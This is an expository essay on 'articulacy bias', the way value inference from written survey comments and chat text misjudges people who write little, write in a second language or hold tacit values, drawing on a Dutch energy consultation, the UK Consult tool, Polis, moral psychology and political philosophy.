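# Articulacy Bias When AI Infers Values from What People Write

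## What it means to infer values from writing

Value inference means using what a person or group writes, chooses or does to estimate what is important to them. Public bodies use it to interpret consultation responses, researchers use it to study what a population cares about, and AI developers use it to fit a system to its users. Much of this work now relies on written text because language models can process large amounts of it cheaply, and this reliance gives an advantage to people who write easily.

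*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 online survey on the future energy policy of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six policies and could then write a reason for each policy they had given points to. A resident might put 70 points on the policy under which inhabitants organise things themselves, put the rest on municipal leadership, and leave every comment box empty. From her points alone, we couldn't tell whether she values making her own decisions, likes working with her neighbours, or expects a lower bill.

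Suppose a respondent writes only "We can do it ourselves." A reader can infer that she values self-determination, or cooperation, but can't tell whether money was a consideration. Her neighbour has the same priorities but is used to writing letters to the newspaper, and he writes two paragraphs that make those priorities clear.

### The terms

A value is a standard a person uses to judge what matters, such as fairness, security or care for nature. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies much of the research, adds that values hold across situations and differ in importance. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, distinguish values from beliefs (what a person takes to be true) and from preferences (what a person chooses over something else).

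A value preference is how important one value is to a person compared with another. Liscio and colleagues express a person's value preferences as a ranking. For two values a and b, a ≽ b means that the person ranks a at least as high as b. If b ≽ a also holds, the two tie. Their definition requires every pair of values to be ranked or tied, though they concede that a person may find some values incomparable. This requirement matters for people who write little, because a tie in the output can mean either that they care equally about two values or that the method found no evidence about either.

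The two main kinds of evidence about a person's values are choices and written reasons. A choice is a vote, a rating or an allocation of points, and needs no explanation in words. A written reason is text a person gives to explain a choice, which Liscio and colleagues call a motivation. They show why both are useful with the example of a household that has installed solar panels. The household may have done so for sustainability, for economic efficiency, for both or for neither, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

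Articulacy is the ability and readiness to put one's reasons into words that the reader, human or machine, understands. A lawyer filling in a survey on a train platform has the ability to explain her reasons but may have little readiness to do so. Long messages can also be inarticulate. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, took 16,447 opening messages in which people asked a chatbot for advice and grouped them by manner of asking. In the largest of their three collections, about one message in six was long but poor in information, with a lot of context and a vague request. The chatbots gave these messages shorter and vaguer answers and did not ask what the person meant, although they did ask in response to another style that was just as under-specified. The contrast held within every group of topics and every band of length. It remains an association, because chat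 logs contain the message and the reply but not what the person wanted.

### Where people use it

Consult, a tool from the British government's in-house AI team, is the clearest case in public consultation. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how a language model classifies each free-text response as agreeing or disagreeing with a proposal, draws up a list of themes, and assigns themes to responses. Themes are not quite values, although "freedom of choice", one of the department's examples, comes close. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult took about two hours and cost £240 to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Consult*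 (2026) notice, published in July, offers departments a waitlist ahead of a full rollout planned for 2027.

Deliberation platforms collect more detail about what individuals think. On Pol.is and Remesh, people submit statements and react to other people's, usually by voting. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, uses a person's short written opinion to predict how they would rank several draft group statements.

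Personalisation is a third use of inferred values. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, and a language model then predicted their answers to Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. The predictions matched the participants' own answers moderately well, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, depends on similar inferences. *Values in the Wild* (2025) searched real conversations between users and Anthropic's model Claude for the values they expressed, and acknowledges that conversation alone cannot fully reveal the underlying values.

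### From invitation to report

Researchers often divide value inference into three tasks. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them as identifying the values relevant to a society, estimating how each member orders those values, and aggregating the orderings into one. All three tasks begin after the evidence has been collected. For someone who writes poorly, problems can arise before then, so a longer sequence that includes earlier steps is more useful.

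1. Invite. An organiser publicises the exercise and poses the question. A resident who reads slowly, or reads another language, may give up at the instructions.
2. Write. Participants explain themselves in a box on a screen. Some leave out reasons that they would give readily in conversation.
3. Label. A person or a program marks which values each text expresses. Five words give the labeller little to go on, and the text ends up with the wrong label or none.
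4. Rank. A method turns labels and choices into an order of values for each person. When it relies on written reasons alone, people who gave few of them get rankings made up mostly of ties, as Liscio and colleagues observed.
5. Combine. Someone merges the individual results into a result for the group. Tied and empty rankings pull it in no direction, which leaves the fluent writers to settle the order.
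6. Report. Officials or researchers publish the finding. Unless they say how many participants wrote nothing, their readers will take it as the view of everyone who took part.

Early errors can carry through to later results. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) builds group-level value systems, and in one case study it takes the individual value systems from earlier estimates based on survey choices and written reasons. Any comment misread in the earlier work therefore becomes data about a person in the later work. Consult has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it sorts responses into agreement and disagreement before looking for themes. A clumsy comment put in the wrong group is then analysed with the wrong comments. Consult's agreement labels matched a senior policy adviser's about 85 percent of the time, which is comparable with human labellers but means they differed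 on roughly one response in seven.

### Articulacy bias and the problems next to it

Articulacy bias is error in inferred values that depends on how well or how much people write, not on what they value. Suppose a person's real ranking of values is r and a method infers the ranking e. The method has an articulacy bias if, with r held fixed, a change in the person's articulacy changes the expected distance between e and r or the direction in which the errors tend to lean. A method that makes the same mistakes about everybody is inaccurate but does not have this bias. The definition is hard to apply because nobody observes r directly.

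Tessler and colleagues warn that if an AI mediator more often misinterprets people "who struggle to articulate their views", the combined result may favour the more articulate, much as a confusing ballot favours voters who can decipher it. Several other faults can skew the result just as much, and they need different fixes.

Unrepresentative recruitment is about who takes part. The Habermas Machine's training data came from 2,110 people recruited through a British crowd-sourcing platform, and too few of them were over 65. That shortfall would remain even if the system had understood every participant perfectly.

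Minority opinions get neglected when individual views are combined. Suppose five neighbours each write a clear paragraph, four in favour of a wind farm and one against, and the summary mentions only support. The summary has left out the fifth neighbour's view, even though nobody misread it. Developers can test for this separately from misreading. In one such test, Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine's first statements weighted minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and that its revised statements tended to give those views more weight than that.

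Prejudice against a dialect doesn't require misunderstanding either. An official may read a comment in a regional dialect, understand it fully, label it correctly, and still take it less seriously because of how it sounds. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* reworded multiple-choice questions from standard American English into other dialects and found that language models' accuracy fell by up to 20 percent, with three grammatical rules accounting for most of the loss. This loss of comprehension is closer to articulacy bias than prejudice is, although answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from inferring values.

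Articulacy bias can affect the resident who wrote five words even when the other problems are absent. The survey reached her, the method counts her equally, and she writes standard Dutch, but the ranking inferred for her is still wrong.

"Articulacy bias" is not an established term, but researchers discuss parts of the problem under other names. Chatbot researchers write about under-specified prompts, and Tessler and colleagues write about imbalances in verbal ability. A glossary entry on *linguistic disfluency bias* describes the philosopher Uwe Peters's 2024 account, in which unfamiliar speech irritates listeners because it is harder to process, and this affects their judgment even when they aren't prejudiced against the speaker's group. In *How the "Accent Penalty" Determines Who Gets Heard*, Zewail, Sepehri and colleagues (2026) examined more than 5,000 TED talks and found that non-native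 accents reduced audience attention regardless of the quality of the content. Both of these sources concern human listeners, and their evidence applies only loosely to a program that labels text.

### Who is affected

People who write little are the easiest group to see, because empty answer boxes can be counted. In the Dutch survey, 876 of the 1,376 participants wrote at least one reason. The other 500 were silent participants, people who make choices but write no reasons. Some were probably busy or had nothing to add. Others find writing hard. The best international figures on this come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs among people aged 16 to 65.

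The OECD's *Adult literacy skills* puts 26 percent of adults at Level 1 or below in literacy, on average across member countries in the latest round, with 10 percent in Japan and 53 percent in Chile. Adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and organised lists when the information is clearly indicated. Those below Level 1 can understand short, simple sentences at most. The share with low skills in literacy, numeracy or both is 31 percent, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, which adds that these adults typically struggle to follow simple instructions or fill out basic forms, and a participatory survey requires both. Most of them are still far from illiterate. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* reports that they judge most basic sentences correctly, though slowly and with effort.

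All of this is indirect evidence about writing. The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines literacy as the ability to read written language, and people answer its sample tasks by tapping, selecting and dragging. *Low literacy in Germany* (Grotlüschen, Buddeberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a German national survey, LEO, that also covers writing.

The German survey also asked low-literate adults whose first language was not German about their skills in that first language. According to LIfBi, a German institute for educational research, 78 percent said they could read and write quite demanding texts in it. These are self-assessments, but the OECD's figures point the same way. In its 2023 survey, 1.7 percent of respondents knew too little of the local language to take the full assessment and gave a short interview in one of 43 languages instead. Of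 these, 91 percent came from abroad and 31 percent held a post-secondary qualification, as did more than half of those in the Netherlands. A town would be wrong to treat their halting Dutch as a sign of thin opinions.

Tacit values, which guide what a person does but go unstated, are harder to see, because the people who hold them may write beautifully. The nearest large measurement concerns taste. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, from short stories to patents. They compared how well two kinds of model predicted the judgments: one that scored texts on criteria somebody could write down, and one that also learned directly from the texts and verdicts. Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and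 law, and 61 to 85 percent in a group of fields that includes fiction and peer review. The percentages do not carry over to values, because Spangher and colleagues stop short of calling the remainder tacit knowledge, and a group's shared taste in stories is not one resident's ranking of fairness and thrift. But they do make it hard to maintain that skilled writers, such as peer reviewers, can always write down what they are judging by.

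A remedy for one group may not help the others. Accepting comments in any language helps an engineer who arrived in the country last year, but not a native speaker who dreads writing comments. The department behind Consult reports, from tests on synthetic responses, that the tool's list of themes is robust to spelling and grammar errors. That helps people who write a full paragraph with misspellings, but not people who write only five words.

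Relying on choices alone includes participants who gave no written reasons, but it brings back the ambiguity that those reasons were meant to resolve. It also requires some arithmetic, since participants have to divide 100 points among six policies. The OECD finds that 64 percent of adults with low skills are weak in both literacy and numeracy, so many people with weak literacy may also struggle with this task.

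Asking people to explain themselves more fully, the obvious remedy for short comments, may make their tacit values harder to infer. Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a model of people's preferences gave to stated criteria, the more of the unstated part it lost, while the reverse did not hold. If values behave like taste in this respect, a longer comment will shift the inferred ranking towards whatever its author finds easiest to say.

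## Deciding whether written reasons show what a person values

Suppose a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân gives most of her 100 points to the policy under which inhabitants organise their own energy, but in the box beneath it writes only about her electricity bill. Other supporters of that policy wrote mostly about making their own decisions, so her points suggest that she values making her own decisions too, while her words suggest that she cares about cost. When a person's choices and reasons conflict, Liscio and colleagues' methods for combining them give priority to the reasons. Whether that is fair to people who write little depends on an argument from philosophy and on the psychological assumptions behind it.

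### The argument for believing the words

A person can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting them for herself, so the philosophers who have treated valuing as a kind of desiring can't be quite right. Samuel Scheffler offers a broader account in *Equality and Tradition*. As Liscio and colleagues relate it, valuing involves both reason and emotion, and part of it is a disposition to treat certain considerations as reasons for acting. Valuing is "deliberatively consequential" in the sense that someone who values privacy, for example, will count a decision's effect on her privacy for or against that decision.

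Getting from there to a comment box takes three premises:

1. A value that moves a person's choice enters her deliberation about it.
2. What enters her deliberation, she will write down when someone asks for her reasons.
3. What she writes, the reader will understand correctly.

Scheffler's account supports only the claim about deliberation, and only in part. A person can be disposed to weigh privacy whenever she deliberates and still make many choices without deliberating. Liscio and colleagues write that values will be visible in the reason *if* the choice rests on deliberation about values, but their notation omits this condition and equates the values mentioned in a reason with the values that influenced the points. Read literally, the notation would imply that no value influenced a choice to give a policy 70 points if the box for the reason was left empty.

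The best argument for using written reasons is that the same choice can reflect many values. In the Dutch survey, annotators marked the values in the reasons that residents gave for "inhabitants do it themselves". Of 590 marks for the five most common values, 305 were for self-determination, 131 for cooperation, 85 for cost-effectiveness, 40 for leadership and 29 for nature and landscape. An analyst who saw only the points and guessed self-determination would have missed the other four values, which made up nearly half of these marks.

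Collecting more choices helps only up to a point. Liscio and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. The same actions fit someone who pursues a goal well and someone who pursues the opposite goal badly. To tell them apart, the observer needs a further assumption about how the person thinks, and a written reason is one source for it.

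Chang and Ferguson compared Americans' answers to closed survey questions about international trade with what Americans said in 2016 when asked openly what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. The open answers showed more complex and ambivalent views, and often more hostile ones, than studies using only closed questions had found.

So reasons can add a great deal when people give them. The three premises are stronger than this, because they also let a reader draw conclusions about what a person left out.

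### Whether values enter deliberation

The best-known challenge comes from moral psychology. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes how people respond to a story about a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people say at once that it was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, then remember that the story rules these out. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but know it's wrong, which Haidt calls being "morally dumbfounded".

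Haidt argues that a quick intuition usually produces the judgment, and reasoning follows when somebody demands a justification. The person then argues like a lawyer defending a client, drawing on justifications that her culture supplies. If he is right, a written reason shows which justifications a person has available. Someone who argues for a living has more of them, and will seem to have more values, or clearer ones.

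Written reasons can also point to the wrong value. Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt and still called the acts wrong. How much an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. An annotator who took those claims at face value would have concluded that some of these people were concerned about safety, when they were reacting out of something closer to disgust.

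On his website, Haidt summarises a study of sexual morality and reports that conservatives were more likely than liberals to become dumbfounded while explaining themselves, and that the two groups differed most over homosexuality and much less over consensual incest. This makes it harder to separate how well people write from what they value. If some values are harder to defend in the vocabulary that educated readers accept, the people who hold them will seem inarticulate on those subjects, however well they write about everything else.

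Incest and flags are cases that favor Haidt's theory, though, and he offers it as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. He allows that people can reason their way to a judgment when their intuition is weak and they are able to think it through. Dividing points among energy policies may be closer to that case, since few people have a gut reaction to battery storage, but many probably do have one to a wind farm behind their house. Fine (2006) adds in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* that reasoning can interrupt automatic judgments, and that these judgments may themselves come from earlier reflection. Someone who thought hard about fairness at twenty may now recognize an unfair tariff immediately and easily explain what is wrong with it.

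Liscio and colleagues address Haidt's objection in a footnote, saying that they aren't modelling how individuals reach moral decisions and that they treat valuing as deliberative in order to support and legitimise participation. That is a reasonable aim for a town council, which can respond to an argument but not to a feeling of disgust. But in another footnote they class their task as descriptive, meaning it aims to find the principles that actually guide people, and Haidt's objection still applies to that task. A council may prioritise stated reasons because they are part of public debate, but it should then present the result as a summary of what people argued.

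A broader challenge, which applies to choices of every kind, is that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, which Haidt retells, people took electric shocks after swallowing a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations. They tolerated four times as much shock as people who had no pill to blame for their symptoms. Only a quarter of them said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The others made up explanations, and one suggested that building radios as a boy had got him used to shocks.

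On this view, a person who explains a choice is applying a general theory about why people make such choices, and that theory may well be correct. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. A resident who rejected a policy because of the price printed beside it will probably say so, since the price is easy to notice and a plausible reason. The order in which the policies appeared on the screen is neither noticeable nor a plausible reason.

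Later evidence suggests that people have more accurate self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports experiments in which people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, described in a table of nine attributes. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices to estimate the weight they gave each attribute, then asked them to report the weights themselves. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Outsiders who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy judged the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices.

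Participants' accuracy in these experiments ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, but neither a test of reasoning ability nor any other personal measure the researchers tried significantly predicted it. This kind of self-knowledge therefore doesn't seem to depend on reasoning ability. Participants reported what they had given weight to by answering guided questions. They had first described their decisions in their own words, but the researchers left those descriptions out of the analysis. The experiments therefore suggest that people often know what they gave weight to, but don't show that they can write it down.

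The setting may also have made participants look more self-aware than they usually are, because the tables named every attribute and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. In a student thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9 percent of 471 participants ranked first the feature that seemed to influence their choices most. Random guessing among the nine features would get about 11 percent. But Farber's participants made only 27 choices each, and simulations for the study of homes and films had shown that it needed many choices to estimate an individual's weights accurately, so some of the mismatch is probably measurement error.

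### Whether people write down what they weighed

A person may know what matters to her and still not write it. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought this was normal in much of moral life. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he argues that people live within frameworks, or background convictions about what is worthwhile or admirable, which they may never have put into words. Suppose a farmer has always left the wet corner of a field unploughed because lapwings nest there. When asked why, he writes "not worth the diesel". An annotator would mark this as cost-effectiveness, although the farmer's tacit value is care for nature.

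Taylor also argued, in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), that putting a conviction into words changes it, because the conviction was partly unformed beforehand. If so, writing in a comment box helps form the value it records. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. Haidt cites work by Timothy Wilson and others in which making people search for reasons temporarily changed their attitudes. He concludes that interviews about moral judgment might not validly measure what people really believe.

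Taylor thinks that some articulations are more faithful than others, and that finding a good one brings people closer to what they care about. The farmer might recognise himself in "I like having the birds there" if somebody suggested it. Taylor's view therefore allows written reasons as evidence of what a person values, but it rules out treating the first sentence they type as final.

Political scientists have used better data to study a narrower question, whether open questions measure attitudes or fluency. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) tested this on questions from the Center for Political Studies, which ran the main American election surveys. If open questions mostly measured the ability to put views into words, many people should fail to answer, and those people should struggle with open questions in general. Almost everyone answered, and the few who didn't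 seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions. Geer (1991) reported a later experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* and found that open answers did, on balance, reflect the concerns that were important to respondents.

These results count in favour of asking for reasons and against blaming every blank on poor writing. They don't carry over directly to a comment box. Interviewers asked the election questions in conversation, whereas more than a third of the participants in the Dutch survey wrote nothing. In American election surveys, though, open answers about the candidates predicted people's votes better when they were given online than in an interview. Also, "He's honest" counts as a response just as a paragraph does. Xu and colleagues, in *Measuring the Response Quality of Open-Ended Questions*, summarise research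 linking the quality of open answers to respondents' interest in the topic, as Geer would expect, but also to their age and education.

Geer's work undermines any inference that people who write nothing lack values. A resident who skips a question because it bores her may still care a great deal about fairness.

### Whether the reader understands what they wrote

The remaining premise is about readers, and the classic dispute over it concerns children's speech. From the late 1950s, the British sociologist Basil Bernstein distinguished two "codes", or ways of using language. Speakers using a restricted code leave unsaid what they assume their listeners already know, while speakers using an elaborated code spell it out. In *Class, Codes and Control* (1971), Bernstein argued that schools demand the elaborated code and that many working-class children get less practice in it than middle-class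 children do.

Bernstein illustrated the difference with two invented accounts of the same series of pictures, based on research by his colleague Peter Hawkins. One child explains that three boys are playing football and that the ball breaks a window. The other says that they're playing and he kicks it and it goes through there. A listener needs to see the pictures to follow the second account, but not the first.

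Some American educators drew a much stronger conclusion, that poor children who spoke this way lacked the language to think logically. The linguist William Labov attacked this view in "The Logic of Nonstandard English" (1969). Larry, a fifteen-year-old from Harlem, argued to an interviewer in a few rapid sentences of Black English that being good doesn't get anyone into heaven. Labov wrote the argument out step by step and found it complex and coherent. He compared it with the speech of a college-educated man whose careful standard English consisted largely of qualifications and repetition. Labov also described Leon, an eight-year-old who barely spoke in a formal interview. When the interviewer came back with potato chips and Leon's best friend, and sat down on the floor, the two boys competed to talk.

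Labov had the stronger case on the main question, whether different speech means different thought, and Bernstein himself protested that he had never equated a restricted code with a lack of ability. Labov's evidence is limited because he chose the speakers and compared only two. But Leon's case alone shows that a short answer can't be trusted as a measure of what a child has to say.

Labov succeeded with Larry partly because he could supply the steps that Larry left out. He knew the dialect, had the whole conversation, and assumed that there was an argument to find. An official with 3,000 comments to read is more like the listener without the pictures. "We can do it ourselves" may be the conclusion of long and sensible reasoning about the last time the municipality took charge of something, but readers who don't know that history will find less in the comment than the writer meant.

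### How much text reveals about each value

Researchers can test the whole chain at once by comparing what people write with a separate measure of what they value. *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), by Brendan Kennedy and colleagues, did this with 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 English-speaking users, an average of about 40 each. The same users had filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers then tried several language-processing methods to predict the questionnaire scores from the posts.

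The measure of success was R², the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average score for everybody, and 1 means they are perfect. R² ranged from 0.04 for fairness to 0.21 for purity, with care, loyalty and authority in between. Since the typical error is proportional to √(1 − R²), reading somebody's posts reduces it by about 2 percent for fairness and 11 percent for purity. The posts contain information about people's values, but too little to justify ranking an individual's values.

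Fairness may be harder to detect than purity because almost anyone will complain about being cheated, so a complaint is weak evidence that the writer values fairness more than other people do. Fewer people write about holiness, and those who do stand out. A scarcity of posts about fairness is a less likely explanation. Moral language of any kind is rare on Facebook, at about 2 percent of posts in a similar collection of private updates, but fairness and cheating made up nearly half of that language, and purity much less.

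An earlier analysis by Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020), *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, counted moral words in the posts of 2,688 people. People with a stronger concern for care or purity used more words for virtues, while those with a stronger concern for authority used fewer words for vices. The pattern for authority is even harder for a reader to notice, because a search for mentions of a value will miss a concern that shows up as less use of certain words.

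Ranking a person's values by how often she mentions them treats one mention of fairness and one of purity as equal evidence, although they aren't. This would misrank even a fluent writer's values, and it would rank a tacit value too low for everyone who holds it. It is safer to compare her mentions of fairness with other people's mentions of fairness than with her own mentions of purity.

Asking people directly "why did you choose this?" should reveal more about their values than their Facebook posts do. Questionnaire scores are also imperfect, which limits how well anything could predict them. The figures are therefore probably too low for a consultation. They apply better to systems that infer values from messages people wrote for some other purpose.

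### When misreading is unjust

Several political philosophers would disagree that a misread comment is an ordinary measurement error, because of who tends to get misread and what they lose.

Lynn Sanders, in "Against Deliberation" (1997), drew on studies of American juries, in which men and people of higher status talk more and have more influence. She argued that when a democracy settles matters by exchanging reasons, it gives a further advantage to people whom others already listen to. She proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to frame it as an argument for the common good. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, in which people are let in but others ignore or patronise them because they speak with too much anger, or tell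 stories where others expect general principles. The resident with five words in her comment box is internally excluded, because the municipality invited her and counted her reply, but her words had no effect on the result.

Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), explains how a person can lack the words for an experience altogether. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she wrote that she had left for personal reasons, and her claim failed. The term "sexual harassment" came out of meetings that she and other women held afterwards. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a society lacks the concept someone needs to explain her experience because people like her have had little part in making its concepts.

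Lists of values can have the same flaw. In the Dutch survey, annotators drew up a list of 18 values from the comments, and Liscio and colleagues then kept the five that came up at least 250 times. This is sensible for an experiment, and they present it as a simplified demonstration. But if the municipality used this method for a real decision, it would be interpreting the 500 silent participants through a list they had no part in making.

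On Fricker's account, misreadings are an injustice when they repeatedly affect people who already have less say. A lawyer who types three words on a train platform may also be misread, but that is bad luck, because nothing about her position in society makes it likely to keep happening.

Defenders of deliberation make two replies. The first widens what counts as a reason. John Dryzek, in *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), admits testimony, storytelling and rhetoric, provided they don't coerce anyone and they connect the particular case to something more general. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), give the example of Senator Carol Moseley Braun, whose impassioned speech in 1993 turned the US Senate against renewing a patent on an emblem with the Confederate flag. The second reply is that the critics need reasons too, because somebody has to argue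 that a practice silences poor people before anyone will change it. Defenders also argue that where argument has no influence, the side with more money or more people wins.

I think most readers should find this argument persuasive for meetings, where a good chair can ask a hesitant speaker what she means. It is much weaker for a survey with no follow-up questions. Sanders and Young don't solve that problem either, because a story or testimony takes at least as many words as an argument. If someone writes nothing, only her choices can show what she values.

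### A rule for weighing reasons and choices

The main problem with the argument from deliberation is how it treats silence, and a little probability shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a person who holds a value mentions it, and *q* the chance that someone who doesn't hold it mentions it. A mention multiplies the odds that the person holds the value by *p*/*q*. Silence multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The numbers below are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

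| Writer | *p* | *q* | Effect of a mention on the odds | Effect of silence on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes at length | 0.80 | 0.10 | × 8 | × 0.22 |
| Writes a few words | 0.20 | 0.02 | × 10 | × 0.82 |

Starting from even odds, mentioning a value raises the probability that it matters to the writer to about 90 percent for either person. If the value goes unmentioned, the probability falls to 18 percent for the person who writes at length, but only to 45 percent for the one who writes less. A method that treats every unmentioned value as irrelevant shows articulacy bias in its simplest form, because it badly misjudges the second writer.

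When a choice fits several values and the person has given a specific reason for it, the AI should give the reason more weight than the choice. When the person has written little or nothing, the AI should estimate their values from their choices. If those choices can't distinguish between certain values, the AI should report the relative importance of those values as unknown, not equal.

Choices deserve more weight than usual when each option was designed to appeal to a different value, or when several separate choices suggest the same value. They also deserve more weight on subjects where people tend to judge first and justify afterwards, or where one answer is plainly more respectable than the rest. If a resident writes warmly about sustainability but gives every point to the cheapest policy, the comment isn't obviously better evidence of what they value than the points are.

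When a person's reasons and choices conflict, it is best to ask her about them. The experiments with homes and films suggest asking her to rate how much each consideration mattered, which doesn't require her to write anything, although people may need an interview to help them state values they find hard to put into words. If nobody can ask, the record should keep both readings. The resident who wrote about her electricity bill has shown that cost matters to her, but she may also value making her own decisions.

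## Collecting evidence from people who write little or in a second language

### Who leaves the comment box empty

An empty comment box is weak evidence about a person's values, and some groups leave it empty more often than others. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) covers 30 open questions from a large American online panel. The median nonresponse rate was 13 percent overall, 17 percent for questions that called for several sentences, and 12 percent for those that called for one word or a short sentence. Women, younger adults and people with less formal education skipped more often, as did Black and Hispanic adults compared with White adults. A town asking its residents for comments would probably get a smaller share of usable answers, because Pew counted "??" as an answer and everyone on its panel had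 already agreed to take surveys.

Among people who did answer, those with a high school diploma or less wrote 74 characters on average and those with a postgraduate degree wrote 107. The difference is one short sentence, such as "My street still has no footpath." In an answer this short, that sentence may be the only mention of a value. People on phones also wrote 33 characters fewer than people on computers, though part of that gap may reflect who owns a computer.

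Non-response to open-ended questions depends heavily on the question. According to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, it has ranged from 3 percent on some questions to just over 50 percent on others within the same panel.

Evidence on first language is scarcer and less consistent. *Open-Ended Survey Questions* (Miller and Lambert, 2014) cites earlier research in which fluent speakers of the survey language were more likely to answer open questions. But *What do web survey panel respondents answer when asked* (Schonlau, 2015) compared two Dutch panels whose surveys ended by asking for remarks, and found that the immigrant panel left them more often, on 5.7 percent of surveys compared with 3.6 percent for the general panel. Complaints that the questions were unclear account for only about a fifth of the gap. The comparison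 is a rough guide to second-language writers, because about a third of the immigrant panel were Dutch people recruited as a control group and another third were the children of immigrants.

People also write more when the fixed answers leave out something they want to say. *In your own words* (2026) describes a survey that asked about identity with both multiple-choice and free-text questions. Members of racial, gender and sexual minorities wrote longer texts than other respondents, and were more likely to say that the text added something important. Schonlau also mentions a survey of 25,000 employees in which dissatisfied staff were more likely to comment. Motivation can evidently outweigh the difficulty of writing, so an organiser shouldn't assume that a group with low literacy or a different first language will stay silent on everything.

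### Voting on other people's statements

The deliberation platform Polis (also written Pol.is) lets people take part without writing anything. Participants see short statements by others, one at a time, and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements. The software stores each person's votes as a row of numbers, places people with similar rows near one another on a map, and marks groups who vote alike.

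This gives a participant who writes nothing as many votes as anyone else, but someone still has to write the statements. If fluent writers supply them all, a resident who cares about something they didn't think of will find no statement about it to vote on. Participants also have to read perhaps dozens of statements, which is hard for adults who read slowly.

Votes are also as ambiguous as any other choice. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point to statements, such as "The AI should be fun", that won broad support when Americans used Polis to pick rules for an AI system. They ask whether a person who votes for such a statement holds any particular value, and whether other supporters hold the same one. They were promoting a rival method, but their objection is sound.

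An organiser can address both problems through the seed statements that usually start a Polis exercise. Klingefjord and colleagues used 25 in each of their two Polis runs. A town could take its seeds from recorded conversations with people who would never fill in a form. It could also word some of them as a trade-off between two values, such as "Residents should run the turbines themselves, even if electricity costs a little more." A vote on that statement is much better evidence about self-determination and cost than a vote on "Local energy is good."

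### Writing in a first language

Machine translation has made it inexpensive to accept comments in any language. A resident types in the language she writes best, a program translates her comment for the analysts, and the organiser keeps the original with the translation.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the German survey, for example, most low-literate adults whose first language wasn't German said they could write demanding texts in their first language. Translation could restore most of these people's articulacy, but it would do little for the rest, or for native speakers who find writing hard.

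Translating residents' comments is not enough, because residents have to understand the question first. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes iDem, a European project that simplifies official language for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project assessed documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations and found that between 92 and 96 percent of the sentences needed simplifying. In iDem's system, one language model marks what makes a sentence hard, such as a technical term or an abbreviated date range, and a larger model uses those marks to rewrite it. For example, the system changes a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" in Scotland to one about how long babies "were expected to live".

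The same rewrite rounded a life expectancy of 76.8 years to 77. That change matters little, but rounding a proposed electricity price could alter how people choose. Someone who knows the policy should check each simplified sentence and its translations before residents see them.

Translation can distort the answers too. When a program turns a blunt comment in Tigrinya into smooth official Dutch, it changes the tone and emphasis in ways the writer can't check. Analysts can't check them either unless one of them reads Tigrinya, so the organiser should have bilingual readers compare a sample of originals and translations.

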